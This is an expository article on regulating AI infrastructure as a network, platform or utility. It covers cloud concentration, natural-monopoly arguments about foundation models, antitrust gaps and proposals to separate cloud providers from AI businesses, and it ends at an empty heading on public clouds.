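# Applying the law of networks, platforms and utilities to AI infrastructure

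## What the law of networks, platforms and utilities is

The law of networks, platforms and utilities (NPU law) is the body of American law governing businesses such as railroads, telephone companies, power companies and banks, on which most other economic activity depends. Ordinary business law leaves companies largely free to choose their customers, prices and other lines of business, but NPU law removes some of those choices. A power company, for example, usually has to connect every household in its territory, at a price that a public commission has approved. Since 2023, several legal scholars have proposed similar rules for two parts of the AI industry: cloud computing (the rental of computing power in remote data centers) and foundation models (the large general-purpose AI models on which other companies build applications).

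The law of networks, platforms and utilities is a recent name for an old field. American law schools once taught it as the law of common carriers, and later as the law of public service corporations, public utilities and regulated industries. Felix Frankfurter, later a Supreme Court justice, taught it at Harvard for nineteen years. Morgan Ricks, Ganesh Sitaraman, Shelley Welton and Lev Menand tried to reunite the field in a 1,200-page casebook, *Networks, Platforms, and Utilities* (2022). The first edition covers postal services, telecommunications, broadband, railroads, airlines, electricity, pipelines, money, operating systems, online marketplaces and internet search.

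In January 2023 the *Yale Journal on Regulation* ran an online symposium on the book. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues dated the field's decline to the last third of the twentieth century, when both American parties came to distrust public administration and trust markets, and deregulation removed many of the old rules. The remaining rules were left to specialists in each industry. Students can take banking law, energy law or communications law, but seldom a course that compares them, so lessons from one industry rarely reach the people who write rules for another. In their view, antitrust law is not a substitute, because it protects competition, while NPU law deals mainly with industries that competition cannot regulate.

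The casebook is about the United States. *The Cambridge Handbook of the Law of Networks, Platforms and Utilities* (Sitaraman, McGaughey and Ricks, 2026), which the publisher scheduled for November 2026, widens the comparison to other countries, including railways in Japan, India and China, electricity in Europe, and banks in Canada and Nigeria. It also adds "social infrastructure", with chapters on Scandinavian childcare and on healthcare. AI does not appear in any of the 36 chapter titles.

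### Which businesses belong

*AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026) describes how lawmakers and courts reasoned by analogy, without a checklist, to decide which businesses this law covers. The businesses share a family resemblance, meaning that their features overlap but no business needs all of them. Over time they have included wharves, grain elevators, slaughterhouses and even blacksmiths who shod horses.

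Networks, platforms and utilities tend to supply inputs to many other activities. Frischmann's *On the Infrastructural Nature of NPUs* gives the example of the electricity grid, which powers toasters, computers, department stores and pizzerias without being designed for any of them. Users pay only for what the power is worth to themselves, but other people often benefit from what they do with it, so market demand understates the value of wide access.

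Networks, platforms and utilities also tend to sell services rather than goods. Someone who buys flour cheaply can resell it to a neighbor whom the miller overcharged. Nobody can resell a train journey already taken, which gives the railroad power to favor one customer over another.

Finally, the market usually has at least one feature that keeps competition weak. It may be a natural monopoly, which one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more could, or a natural oligopoly, which has room for only a few firms. It may have network effects, which make a telephone, for example, more useful as more people own one. A firm may have a functional monopoly, meaning that some of its customers have no practical alternative, often because switching costs too much. Or firms may need to interconnect, as postal services do to carry a letter across a border.

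A local power company has most of these features. Nearly everyone uses electricity to do something else. A second set of poles and wires down every street would be expensive and reach no new customers, and a household cannot switch to another company's wires. Network effects are weak, since a household's appliances work no better when its neighbors buy the same ones, but the company still resembles other networks, platforms and utilities.

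A seller of video games fails the test even if it has a monopoly. Grewal observes in *On "NPU-ness"*, another contribution to the symposium, that monopoly prices for games would hurt players as consumers but barely affect their standing as citizens. Games are also mostly an end in themselves, not an input to anything else. A supermarket chain falls between the two, and Grewal accepts that it has some "NPU-ness".

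In *What Are Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, Josh Macey and Genevieve Lakier doubted that a test this loose defines a field at all. The casebook opens by defining a network as a system of links and nodes that connects users or places, and they asked why that would not also cover healthcare, insurance, or the chain that brings food from farm to supermarket. If the real reason for leaving those out is that few people were calling to regulate them, they argued, then the boundary is political and the label is not much of an explanation. They suggested that it might be better to study each peculiar industry separately.

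Ricks, Sitaraman and colleagues replied in their closing post, *Concluding Thoughts*, that Macey and Lakier had focused on a preliminary sketch and overlooked the functional test that follows it. They wrote that membership is a matter of degree and that few social categories have sharp boundaries. They left several candidates open for debate, including AI and semiconductor factories. The field has since moved toward some of the industries that Macey and Lakier named. The Handbook has chapters on healthcare, and Brian Shearer argued in 2026, for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Project on Networks, Platforms, and Utilities*, that property insurance is an NPU industry and that American law already treats it as one.

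The reply is convincing as a defense of the concept but less helpful to a legislature, because a company either has a legal duty or does not. The European Union's Digital Markets Act of 2022 shows one way to turn a question of degree into a rule. According to de Streel's Handbook chapter, *EU Big Tech Laws* (2026), the Act presumes that a platform is an important gateway if it has more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union, but lets the company argue otherwise. Microsoft did so successfully for its Bing search engine. De Streel thinks the Act is becoming a form of utility law, though it was not drafted as one.

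### What the rules are for

Sitaraman sorts the field's aims into three groups. The industrial policy aims are to build infrastructure across a whole territory, keep the service running, and avoid price wars that ruin every firm in the market. The fair dealing aims include preventing monopoly prices, poor service, and favoritism between similar customers. The social aims are to provide wide access to the service and keep private wealth from dominating democracy. Many of the field's rules protect businesses from other businesses and only indirectly protect consumers.

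These aims can conflict. Suppose a power company serves 900 households in a town, at a cost of $20 a month each, and 100 in a remote valley, at $80 each. To cover its costs with a single price, it must charge $26. Each town household then pays $6 above cost, which covers the shortfall of $54 for each valley household. If a rival offers the town power at $22 and the town switches, the company is left with 100 customers who each cost $80 and pay $26. Regulators call taking only the low-cost customers cream-skimming, and the traditional remedy was to keep the rival out, which preserves wide access but also shelters a monopolist.

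Macey and Lakier, who tell the same story about a railroad, argue that access does not require the monopoly, because regulators can make every competing seller contribute to the cost of the subsidized service. In the example, a $6 levy on each town household's bill, whichever company supplies the household, raises the $5,400 that the valley needs. Ricks and colleagues replied with evidence from American states that let households choose among competing electricity sellers. They cite a 2022 paper by Jenya Kahn-Lang, which found that low-income households in such a market paid systematically higher prices than richer ones. The finding is evidence against one kind of open entry, but it does not show that excluding rivals would have served those households better.

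### The tools

De Streel reports that the casebook divides the field's tools into rules on access, price and industry structure. The table defines the tools that matter most for AI. It also includes the public option, which *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) presents alongside NPU law rather than as part of it.

| Tool | Definition | For a power company |
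|---|---|---|
| Duty to serve (equal access) | The provider must accept all customers who meet reasonable terms. | It must connect any household in its territory that will pay the standard charge. |
| Nondiscrimination rule (neutrality) | The provider must treat similarly situated customers alike in price and service. | Two bakeries with the same usage pay the same rate, even if the company owns one of them. |
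| Rate regulation | A public body controls prices, usually by reference to costs and a permitted return. | A commission approves the price of each unit of electricity. |
| Interoperability rule | Rival systems must work together, or customers must be able to move between them. | It must let neighboring grids connect to its wires. |
| Structural separation | The owner of infrastructure may not enter specified other lines of business. | The owner of the wires may not own power stations. |
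| Entry restriction | A new competitor needs official permission. | No rival may string a second set of wires without a license. |
| Public option | A public body offers the service alongside private firms. | A public utility sells electricity in competition with the private company. |

One tool is often not enough on its own. As de Streel explains, a right of access is worth little if the network's owner can give its own retail business better terms, so access rules come with nondiscrimination rules. A monopolist can obey both and still overcharge everyone equally, so regulators may also control prices. Where officials cannot detect unequal treatment, lawmakers may separate the network from the retail business to remove the owner's motive to discriminate.

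Macey and Lakier further objected that all of this assumes competent regulators. As early as 1898, Samuel Insull, who ran the electricity company Chicago Edison, was asking for regulated local monopolies, which suited the company's business interests. His business empire collapsed in the Great Depression, revealing that captive customers had been bearing the risks of its holding companies. Macey and Lakier wrote that some utilities with regulated rates now buy coal from their own affiliates at above-market prices and use their exclusive territories to obstruct rooftop solar power.

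Ricks and colleagues replied that administrability has to be judged against the alternatives. Deregulated markets need supervision too, and structural separation can be easier to enforce than rules about conduct because officials need not police every transaction. The coal example partly supports this, since a utility that may not own a coal supplier has no affiliate to overpay. But it is also a failure of rate regulation in the industry with perhaps the longest experience of it, and anyone who proposes price controls for a younger industry has to take that into account.

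### The AI stack

Which of these tools might suit AI depends on who supplies whom. Narechania and Sitaraman divide the AI supply chain, or "AI stack", into four layers. Chips are at the bottom, followed by cloud computing, models and applications, and each layer depends on the one below it.

At the bottom layer, Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates their manufacture. Sitaraman's 2025 post *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* also points to the Dutch firm ASML, whose lithography machines are essential to advanced chipmaking. Three "hyperscalers" hold most of the cloud layer. Asad Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (Issues in Science and Technology, winter 2026) put Amazon's share of cloud revenue at 29%, Microsoft's at 20% and Google's at 13%.

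The model layer includes training data, the models themselves and the means of accessing them. Developers can download some models from online hubs. Others stay on their owners' systems, and outside developers use them through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Google among the few companies whose models many startups depend on. Those companies also compete with the startups in the top layer, where consumers use products such as ChatGPT and Claude.

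Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a joke. The request probably starts in a web browser or phone app, and Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) stress in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that large technology companies control those entry points too. The ChatGPT application passes the words to a model, which runs on servers in a cloud company's data center. Chips in those servers carry out the calculations that produce the reply. When Narechania and Sitaraman traced such a request in 2024, the model was GPT-4, the cloud was Microsoft's Azure, and the chips were designed by Nvidia and made by TSMC. The sequence of layers is still the same, but OpenAI now has newer models and may use a different cloud. A timeline on the website KubeDojo records that OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the exclusive terms of their partnership with looser ones in April 2026.

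The number of companies involved in running a chatbot varies widely. A question to Google's Gemini can go from a Google application to a Google model in a Google data center, on chips that Google designed. This is vertical integration, in which one company operates at several layers of the same supply chain. A startup with its own chatbot may have to pay a model company, which pays a cloud company. If either supplier also sells a chatbot, it has a reason to give its own product better terms than it gives the startup, a practice competition lawyers call self-preferencing.

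## Whether AI infrastructure fits the case for utility regulation

The economic case for regulating AI infrastructure as a utility starts with the cost of training, or building a model from data. Training an advanced model is expensive, but using it to answer one more question costs very little. In *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly* (2022), Tejas Narechania argued that the average computing cost of an answer therefore keeps falling as a company serves more users, so one company may be able to supply a market more cheaply than several. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) reached a similar conclusion about the most capable models. Narechania and Sitaraman extended the argument to the whole AI stack in 2024.

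### How fixed costs can produce a monopoly

A market for a quantity Q is a natural monopoly if C(Q) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂), where C is total cost and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts two firms would supply if they split the market. The simplest cost function with this property is C(q) = F + cq, where F is the fixed cost, such as training a model, c is the cost of each further unit of service, and q is the number of units. Two firms that split the market pay F twice, but their unit costs still total cQ. The table illustrates this with invented figures, with c at $1.

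| Fixed cost per firm | Units sold | Total cost, one firm | Total cost, two firms | Added by the second firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | 1bn | $3bn | $5bn | 67% |
| $2bn | 10bn | $12bn | $14bn | 17% |
| $20bn | 10bn | $30bn | $50bn | 67% |

In the first row, a single firm's average cost is $3 a unit. If a second firm enters and competition pushes the price down to $1, neither firm recovers its $2 billion. A rival that foresees this stays out, so the incumbent can charge $6, more than two firms would have needed to cover their costs. Regulators traditionally allowed the monopoly but held its price near $3.

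In the second row, demand is ten times larger, so the duplicated $2 billion matters much less. The market still meets the formal definition, but customers might gladly accept 17% higher total costs to get the benefits of competition. In the third row, the fixed cost has grown as fast as demand, so the original problem returns. For AI, much therefore depends on whether the cost of developing models is growing faster than their use.

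Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* that training costs are small relative to the market. They estimate that training GPT-4 cost roughly $100 million and cite speculation that GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. Running ChatGPT for all its users may cost around $5 billion, and they expected OpenAI's 2025 revenue to exceed $13 billion. On those figures, one company would spend $6 billion to serve the market, and two would spend $7 billion in total, which is 17% more, the same difference as in the second row.

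That calculation probably understates the fixed cost. It includes only one training run, whereas Vipra and Korinek also include data and staff, and note that published estimates usually omit trial runs. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading AI companies lose money, and attribute the losses mainly to spending on research, development and growth. But if a company has to repeat its research spending every year to keep up, that spending is a fixed cost too. If the fixed cost were $10 billion, one company would spend $15 billion and two would spend $25 billion in total, so the second would again add 67%.

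Investors have so far been willing to pay these costs for several competing companies. Early in 2026, OpenAI raised $110 billion from backers including Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, and Anthropic raised $30 billion. High fixed costs have clearly not kept every rival out, but some rivals may not recover their money. In *After the AI Crash* (March 2026), the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator warned that trillions of dollars of AI investment could end in an economy-wide crash.

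### Cheaper followers and the value of data

A large training budget also buys only a temporary lead. Goldstein and Salib cite researchers at Epoch AI, who estimated that training costs halve about every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $125 million in two years. Goldstein and Salib observe that railroads would not have been much of a monopoly problem if the cost of laying track had fallen that quickly in the nineteenth century. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train its V3 model in late 2024, and V3 far outperformed GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. DeepSeek's figure excludes the cost of earlier research, as does the figure for GPT-4.

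Vipra and Korinek expected a split market, with a few companies selling the most advanced models and intense competition behind them, and that split has lasted. Goldstein and Salib count three leading developers (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google), with xAI as a possible fourth, and several makers of open models about six months behind. Prices have also fallen quickly. OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens (small pieces of text) for its o3 model in early 2025, and $1.25 for the more capable GPT-5 that August. A secure monopolist would have had little reason to cut its price by seven-eighths. But the companies behind the leaders restrain prices only for work that a slightly older model can do, and a customer who needs the best model still has only three or four suppliers.

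Narechania also argued that data would entrench the first successful company. Its users' questions and reactions help improve the product, and a better product attracts more users. Vipra and Korinek considered this effect minor compared with the fixed costs. Since then, according to Goldstein and Salib, progress has come mainly from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems in a virtual environment and training strengthens the behavior that led to correct answers. Engineers can build those environments without a large user base. According to *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* (2026), competition authorities' fears about large platforms' control of data are overstated.

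The data argument is therefore weaker than it looked in 2022, with two qualifications. First, a company must pay for good virtual environments however few customers it has, so part of the barrier has moved from data to fixed costs. Second, some fields still depend on records that few companies can get. Google, for example, made a deal with the Ascension hospital group for access to patient records, and bought the fitness-tracker company Fitbit for $2.1 billion partly to obtain health data.

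### The case at the other layers

The case for utility regulation is stronger in cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold 62% of the market, on the figures given earlier. Their shares have also been stable. In 2024 Narechania and Sitaraman put Amazon above 30% and Microsoft near 20%, with Google behind them, and the shares reported for 2026 are similar. Cloud computing provides 66% of Amazon's profits (Ramzanali 2026).

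Building data centers on this scale takes vast amounts of capital, but the difficulty of leaving a cloud may matter just as much. A customer that moves may have to rewrite software, hire people who know the new system and pay "egress fees" to take its data out. Some businesses have said a 20% discount would not persuade them to switch. A new company can choose among three large sellers, but once it has built its product on one, it may have no practical alternative.

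The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz estimated in 2021 that the top fifty public software companies could gain about $100 billion in market value by replacing rented clouds with their own. Narechania and Sitaraman take this as a sign of high prices. It also suggests that scale alone does not explain why customers stay. If a software company can supply itself for less than Amazon charges, Amazon's markup must exceed the savings from its size, and the company stays because leaving is difficult. Rules that make switching easier would address that problem more directly than price controls.

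New cloud companies do appear, but their success can depend on the companies that supply their chips. Vipra and Korinek describe how Nvidia gave CoreWeave preferential access to its chips, which made the cloud market more competitive. Microsoft then contracted with CoreWeave for capacity to serve OpenAI. A new company that relies on one dominant company for chips and another for orders can put only limited competitive pressure on either.

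Cloud computing is better described as an oligopoly with captive customers than as a strict natural monopoly. McNish (2026) argues in the *Vermont Law Review* that economists defined natural monopoly so narrowly that no real business could qualify, and proposes a broader five-part test. NPU law is already broader, since natural oligopoly and captive customers both count toward classifying an industry as a network, platform or utility.

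The chip industry is even more concentrated than cloud computing. Narechania and Sitaraman cite estimates that Nvidia had 80% to 95% of the market for AI processors in 2023. TSMC had 58.5% of contract chip manufacturing in 2022, against 15.8% for Samsung, its nearest rival. ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and each machine costs up to $200 million. But utility rules fit chips less well, because chips are goods that buyers can resell and because designers can challenge Nvidia without building a factory, as Google has done with its own AI processors.

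Applications are the weakest candidate, since many companies make them and new ones appear constantly. The danger to application companies comes from their suppliers. Vipra and Korinek worry less about a concentrated model market than about model companies extending their power into their customers' businesses. For instance, OpenAI gave a few chosen partners early access to GPT-4 before releasing it. *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* (Ramzanali, 2025) describes a similar problem with cloud companies that favor some customers when computing power is scarce and sign exclusive agreements that shut out new competitors. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave vertical integration out of their analysis, so their criticism could be right about models without weakening the case for regulating clouds.

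### Whether open models solve the problem

In 2024 Narechania and Sitaraman gave four reasons to doubt that open models, which anyone can download and run, would solve the problem of concentration. They pointed out that openness is a matter of degree, that open models leave the chip and cloud layers as concentrated as before, that large companies could use their control of those layers against open models, and that a dominant company can use openness to strengthen its position.

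The point about the lower layers has held up best. A downloaded model still needs chips and somewhere to run, and better models don't reduce the hyperscalers' share of the cloud. The point about degrees of openness also still holds. Meta's license for Llama 3.1, for example, required the company's permission for applications with more than 700 million users. But few businesses will reach that limit, and a partly open model can still give them a cheap alternative.

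Narechania and Sitaraman were less successful in predicting the effects of dependence on large companies. They thought that open models might quickly fall behind proprietary ones, because the owners of proprietary models also control clouds, chips and popular products. Two years later, Goldstein and Salib found that open models still matched the frontier models of six months earlier. One reason may be that users can move a downloaded model from one cloud to another, so no single cloud company can easily block its use. Self-preferencing remains a danger, since a hyperscaler can build its own model into its office software and search engine.

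Their warning about strategic openness rests on precedents such as Android, which Google gave away and which became half of a duopoly in phone operating systems. Meta likewise expected outside developers to improve its free models in ways it could use. DeepSeek's success makes it harder to describe open models as just a tool of the American technology companies. But the supply of open models depends on companies continuing to release them. Vipra and Korinek recount that OpenAI released its early models openly and then stopped, and businesses that rely on today's free models have no right to receive their successors. Open models have so far provided stronger competition than skeptics expected, but only at the model layer.

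### Why antitrust may not be enough

Rivals can already sue a powerful AI company under antitrust law if it harms them. Narechania and Sitaraman prefer ex ante regulation, meaning rules set before harm occurs, partly because the Supreme Court has made several relevant kinds of lawsuit hard to win.

In predatory pricing, a company sells below cost until its rivals leave, then raises its prices. Under *Brooke Group* (1993), a plaintiff must show that the company is likely to recover its losses. In 2023 several AI companies gave the public free access to their chatbots, which Vipra and Korinek called a clear case of selling below cost. A plaintiff would have struggled to prove that higher prices would follow, and the steep fall in prices since then suggests that it was reasonable to doubt they would.

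Antitrust law leaves a wider gap on price squeezes. Suppose a model company charges a startup $8 a month per user for access to its model and sells its own chatbot for $7. If the startup matches that price, it loses money on every customer before paying its staff. In *linkLine* (2009), internet providers brought a similar complaint against AT&T, which sold them wholesale connections and competed with them for households. The Supreme Court held that AT&T had no antitrust duty to sell to them wholesale, and so no duty to offer terms on which they could compete. A nondiscrimination rule would fill this gap by requiring the model company to offer the startup the same terms as its own chatbot business.

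Rivals might instead invoke the essential facilities doctrine. It requires a monopolist to share a facility that competitors cannot reasonably duplicate, if sharing is feasible and the monopolist has refused. In *Trinko* (2004), the Supreme Court declined to adopt or reject the doctrine and warned that forced sharing might discourage investment. Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that parts of the AI stack could qualify. But even a sympathetic court might find the doctrine a poor fit for cloud computing, because three large companies offer the service and none is a monopolist.

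Lawsuits also take years, and each one covers only the companies and conduct before the court. Network effects and switching costs may have made the damage permanent by the time a judge rules. Private companies may hesitate to sue a supplier whose chips, cloud or model they still need. Ramzanali and Lenhart add that the United States has accumulated "regulatory debt" by stretching laws written for other purposes to cover new technologies. They want Congress to write suitable laws and create an expert agency.

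These are good reasons to think antitrust law would miss some abuses, but they do not establish how common those abuses are. Narechania and Sitaraman themselves note no obvious sign that ASML, the most complete monopolist in the stack, has exploited its position. The argument for acting early is strongest for conduct, such as the price squeeze, that a company has a clear motive to engage in and a court has little power to stop.

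### Speed, innovation and protected incumbents

Recent history gives critics of regulation some support. In 2017 Google had money, data centers and the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which its researchers had just invented. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. Large technology companies financed both challengers, but Goldstein and Salib reply that capital always comes from earlier successes and that no established company, including Microsoft, owns either challenger outright. The episode is strong evidence that newcomers can enter the model layer, but weak evidence about the cloud layer, where OpenAI and Anthropic became customers of the established companies.

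In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer argues more broadly that rival firms discover through market competition which technologies and business models work, and that officials cannot know the answer in advance. For example, a law barring cloud companies from designing chips would have prevented Google from developing its AI processors, one of the main challenges to Nvidia. Narechania and Sitaraman acknowledge this risk and advise against separating chips from clouds for now. Thierer mainly attacks government ownership of AI companies and names generally applicable regulation as a better way to address concerns, so the argument is stronger against public stakes in AI companies than against a rule on equal treatment.

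Another common objection is that AI changes too fast for regulators. Narechania and Sitaraman answer that the technology may change quickly while the structure of the industry stays the same, and that waiting lets companies gain the political power to block any rules. They have been right about the cloud, where the same three companies lead in much the same order, but less so about models, where reinforcement learning and DeepSeek changed the economics within about a year of their article. Rules that assumed user data was decisive would already look dated.

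Utility rules have sometimes stayed in force after the reasons for them were gone. Trucks ended the railroads' hold on freight, and Goldstein and Salib list airlines among the industries that resembled natural monopolies but turned out not to be. Federal agencies controlled entry and prices in airlines and trucking until Congress deregulated them in 1978 and 1980, respectively. These controls protected existing carriers from competition that was possible. The lesson applies most directly to entry restrictions and price controls. A duty to treat customers alike does less harm if competition arrives, because it does not keep new competitors out.

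The dispute over innovation is the hardest to settle because each side is concerned with different innovators. Goldstein and Salib draw on the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that the prospect of temporary market power can encourage companies to invent. Suppose a company tries five designs at $1 billion each and one succeeds. If a regulator lets it recover only the cost of the successful design, it loses $4 billion and will try fewer designs next time. Narechania and Sitaraman are more concerned with the businesses that build on models and clouds. Investors may refuse to fund a startup if its supplier can copy its product or raise its costs. Narechania and Sitaraman credit nondiscrimination and separation rules in telecommunications with helping internet applications flourish. The two arguments can both be true, and together they support fair-access rules more than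 price controls on new models.

Regulation can also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. Vipra and Korinek note that the heads of Google and OpenAI both asked for AI regulation in 2023, and that large firms can absorb compliance costs more easily than small ones. Sitaraman acknowledges that established businesses can benefit from utility law, which is why some people see the field as a product of regulatory capture. Lawmakers can reduce this danger by applying duties only to companies above a certain size, as the European Union does for digital platforms, but large companies can still lobby over what those duties require.

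### Matching tools to layers

In the October 2026 post, Sitaraman divides the problem into two questions: which layers of the AI stack warrant regulation, and which tools suit each layer. Sitaraman emphasizes that utility law never applied a single model to every industry.

In their 2024 article, Narechania and Sitaraman rely mainly on industrial policy for chips, citing the $52.7 billion that Congress committed to American semiconductor programs in 2022, and warn against subsidies that entrench the leading firms. Where clouds and chips are integrated, they favor interoperability rules, nondiscrimination rules or a public cloud over forcing companies to separate the two. Ramzanali focuses on the cloud layer and proposes interoperability and nondiscrimination rules first, with structural separation if necessary. Vipra and Korinek propose that regulators ensure reasonable prices, equal access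 and adequate quality for the most advanced models, with a lighter role for competition policy for less advanced ones.

The sharpest disagreement is over the price of advanced models. Goldstein and Salib would do nothing for now, even if some market power existed, and they consider price and quality controls especially harmful. Their position is the stronger one at present because prices are falling and several companies are competing. It would weaken if there were fewer leading developers, or if the developers behind them stopped catching up.

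## Separating cloud computing from AI businesses, and public alternatives

Structural separation and public options change who owns infrastructure, whereas most utility rules restrict what a company may do with the infrastructure it owns. For AI, both proposals focus on cloud computing.

### When a supplier is also a rival

A cloud company can be an AI developer's supplier, investor and competitor at the same time. Microsoft supplied OpenAI with computing power, invested nearly $14 billion in it, and used its models to build Copilot, a chatbot that competes with ChatGPT. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic, provides it with cloud computing and chips, and develops its own AI models.

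*How to Regulate the Cloud* (Ramzanali, 2025) argues that these overlapping interests lead hyperscalers to treat customers unequally. For example, the Federal Trade Commission found that one hyperscaler had given a startup lower priority for scarce chips in order to serve a large AI partner. In August 2025, the hyperscalers' catalogs of ready-to-use models also reflected their investments. Microsoft offered GPT-5, Google offered Gemini and Claude, and Amazon offered Claude. Customers could usually get a missing model another way, but less conveniently. This pattern may not last, since OpenAI and Microsoft loosened their exclusive terms in April 2026.

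American lawmakers faced a similar conflict with the railroads. Suppose two mines each produce coal for $2 a ton, and a railroad charges both $2 a ton for a trip that costs the railroad $1. The independent mine cannot sell its coal for less than $4 a ton without losing money. If the railroad owns the other mine, its combined cost is $3, so it can sell at $3.50 and drive the independent mine out of business, even though both mines pay the same official rate. The railroad could also deliver its rival's coal late and blame the weather.

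The Hepburn Act of 1906 targeted the motive for such behavior, since a railroad with no coal to sell gains nothing by delaying another company's coal. As Narechania and Sitaraman explain, the act barred railroads from carrying any goods except timber from companies in which they had a stake.

A ban on a line of business is also easier to enforce than a rule about conduct. To enforce equal treatment, officials have to compare prices, delivery times and contract terms, or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to accuse their supplier. With a ban, they mainly have to find out whether the railroad owns a mine, though even that can be complicated. In *United States v. Delaware & Hudson* (1909), the Supreme Court held that a railroad could carry coal from a separate company in which it only held shares, which left a large gap in the law.

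Congress separated railroads from steamboat lines in 1912 and commercial banks from investment banks in 1933. Such rules were common until the 1970s.

### Where the blueprint draws the line

Ramzanali's September 2025 blueprint includes a draft federal bill that would apply the same idea to the cloud by separating two groups of businesses. The first group provides rented computing infrastructure, such as servers and storage, and development platforms, on which customers build and run their own software. The second provides AI models, AI applications and finished software, such as web-based email. One year after the bill became law, no company could do business in both groups.

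The bill would avoid the gap in the Hepburn Act. A 25% stake would count as control, and a smaller stake would also be illegal if it gave the holder access to competitively sensitive information or influence over strategy. The separated companies could not share directors, staff or contractors, who might carry information between them. A cloud company could still use AI to improve its own operations.

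The bill has no size threshold because, Ramzanali reasons, small businesses play no meaningful part in the cloud market and new entrants should meet the same standards. But Oracle and IBM, which have much smaller shares than the three leaders, also sell both cloud services and business software, so the bill would split them too. The blueprint exempts private clouds, which a company runs only for itself, because companies of all sizes have them.

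| Company | What it would sell or spin off | What it could keep | What the private-cloud exemption allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google Cloud's infrastructure and development platforms | Gemini, Search, Gmail, YouTube | Data centers that serve only Google's own products |
| Microsoft | Azure's infrastructure and development platforms | Windows, Office, Copilot, its stake in OpenAI | Data centers that serve only Microsoft's own products |
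| Amazon | Amazon Web Services | The online store, Alexa, its AI models, its stake in Anthropic | Data centers that serve only the store and Amazon's other products |
| Meta | Nothing | All its businesses | All the data centers it builds for its own AI |

Google could keep training Gemini in its own data centers as long as it rented none of that capacity to outsiders. It would have to divide any buildings that serve both its own products and cloud customers. The bill does not restrict chip design, so either resulting company could take the team that designs Google's AI processors.

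Separation would end Microsoft's role as OpenAI's supplier, and with it Microsoft's control over a competitor's computing power. Microsoft would still be OpenAI's investor, customer and rival, so some conflicts between the two companies would remain.

The draft bill bars a cloud company from owning any business that "utilizes" an AI model. That would include almost any modern online store, so Amazon could not avoid a split by selling its AI businesses. The ban also covers any business that makes AI models available to others. Read literally, it would stop even an independent Amazon Web Services from offering a catalog of other companies' models, although a neutral catalog poses no obvious conflict of interest.

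Meta would give up nothing unless it started renting out its data centers. Ramzanali acknowledges that the exemption leaves this form of vertical integration in place. The exemption would also let Google keep its data centers and AI business if it closed its cloud to outside customers, which would leave those customers with two large suppliers instead of three. Google is unlikely to give up more than $40 billion a year in cloud revenue, but a smaller company might close its cloud.

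*After the AI Crash* (Ramzanali, 2026) proposes a broader rule that would bar companies that develop AI models, or software that uses AI, from owning any data centers, chip businesses or power plants. Meta would have to sell its data centers, Nvidia would have to sell its investments in AI developers, and OpenAI would have to leave Stargate, its data center joint venture.

The precedent is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which split J. P. Morgan & Co. into a commercial bank and an investment bank. Congress partly repealed the act in 1999. Like that law, the proposal aims to stop losses in one business from spreading to another. But a rule this broad would affect many companies outside the cloud market. A bank that writes its own AI software, for example, might have to sell the data center that runs it.

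### The costs of a breakup

Separation could eliminate some of the benefits of designing chips, clouds and models together. To limit that loss, Narechania and Sitaraman would let regulators allow one company to own both chip and cloud businesses, and the 2025 blueprint would permit the same arrangement. Neither proposal would let a company that rents out servers also own the models that run on them.

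Separate companies can still design technology together. Microsoft designed its Maia chip with OpenAI, and Anthropic uses Amazon's chips. But in both cases the cloud company had also invested billions of dollars in the AI developer, and the bill would prohibit most such investments. These partnerships therefore do not show that joint design would work as well without financial ties.

AI developers could also lose some of their largest investors. In early 2026, OpenAI expected to keep spending more cash than it took in until 2030. Ramzanali replies that some of the investment is circular. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer and receives $8 billion back in payment for servers, demand for servers looks strong even if few outside customers are paying for AI. After separation, developers would have to raise money from investors that don't also sell them servers.

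This reply is partly persuasive about financial risk, but separation could still reduce competition. Hyperscalers helped finance both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's search business and Microsoft's software business could still invest in AI developers after a breakup, but a strict separation rule in 2019 might have left fewer leading developers today.

Drawing a line between cloud services is harder than drawing one between railroads and coal. Amazon's cloud business lists 356 products and Microsoft's more than 300. A database that answers questions in plain English could count as a development platform or as an AI application. The bill requires the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish a list of common product categories within six months. But the ban would take effect even if the list left hard cases open, and injured businesses could sue for triple damages. Separation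 is simple to enforce only after products have been classified, so the bill would work better if an agency could make binding decisions in advance.

Shareholders might lose less from a breakup than the word suggests because, as Ramzanali points out, they would receive something of value in exchange for the cloud business. Some analysts expect the businesses to be worth more separately, partly because some customers dislike renting servers from a competitor. However, none of the three hyperscalers has split off its cloud business, which suggests that their managers see some value in keeping the businesses together.

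The historical evidence for large benefits is mixed. In 1969, under antitrust pressure, IBM began selling software separately from its computers, and Ramzanali credits that decision with creating the modern software industry. But IBM kept both businesses. The government sued for a full separation but dropped the case 13 years later. The episode is therefore better evidence for rules against bundling than for forced sales.

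Even a successful separation would leave the same three companies controlling most cloud computing. They could still charge high prices or turn customers away, so Narechania and Sitaraman would combine separation with equal-treatment rules. A public cloud could push prices down by giving customers another provider.

### How a public cloud could lower prices

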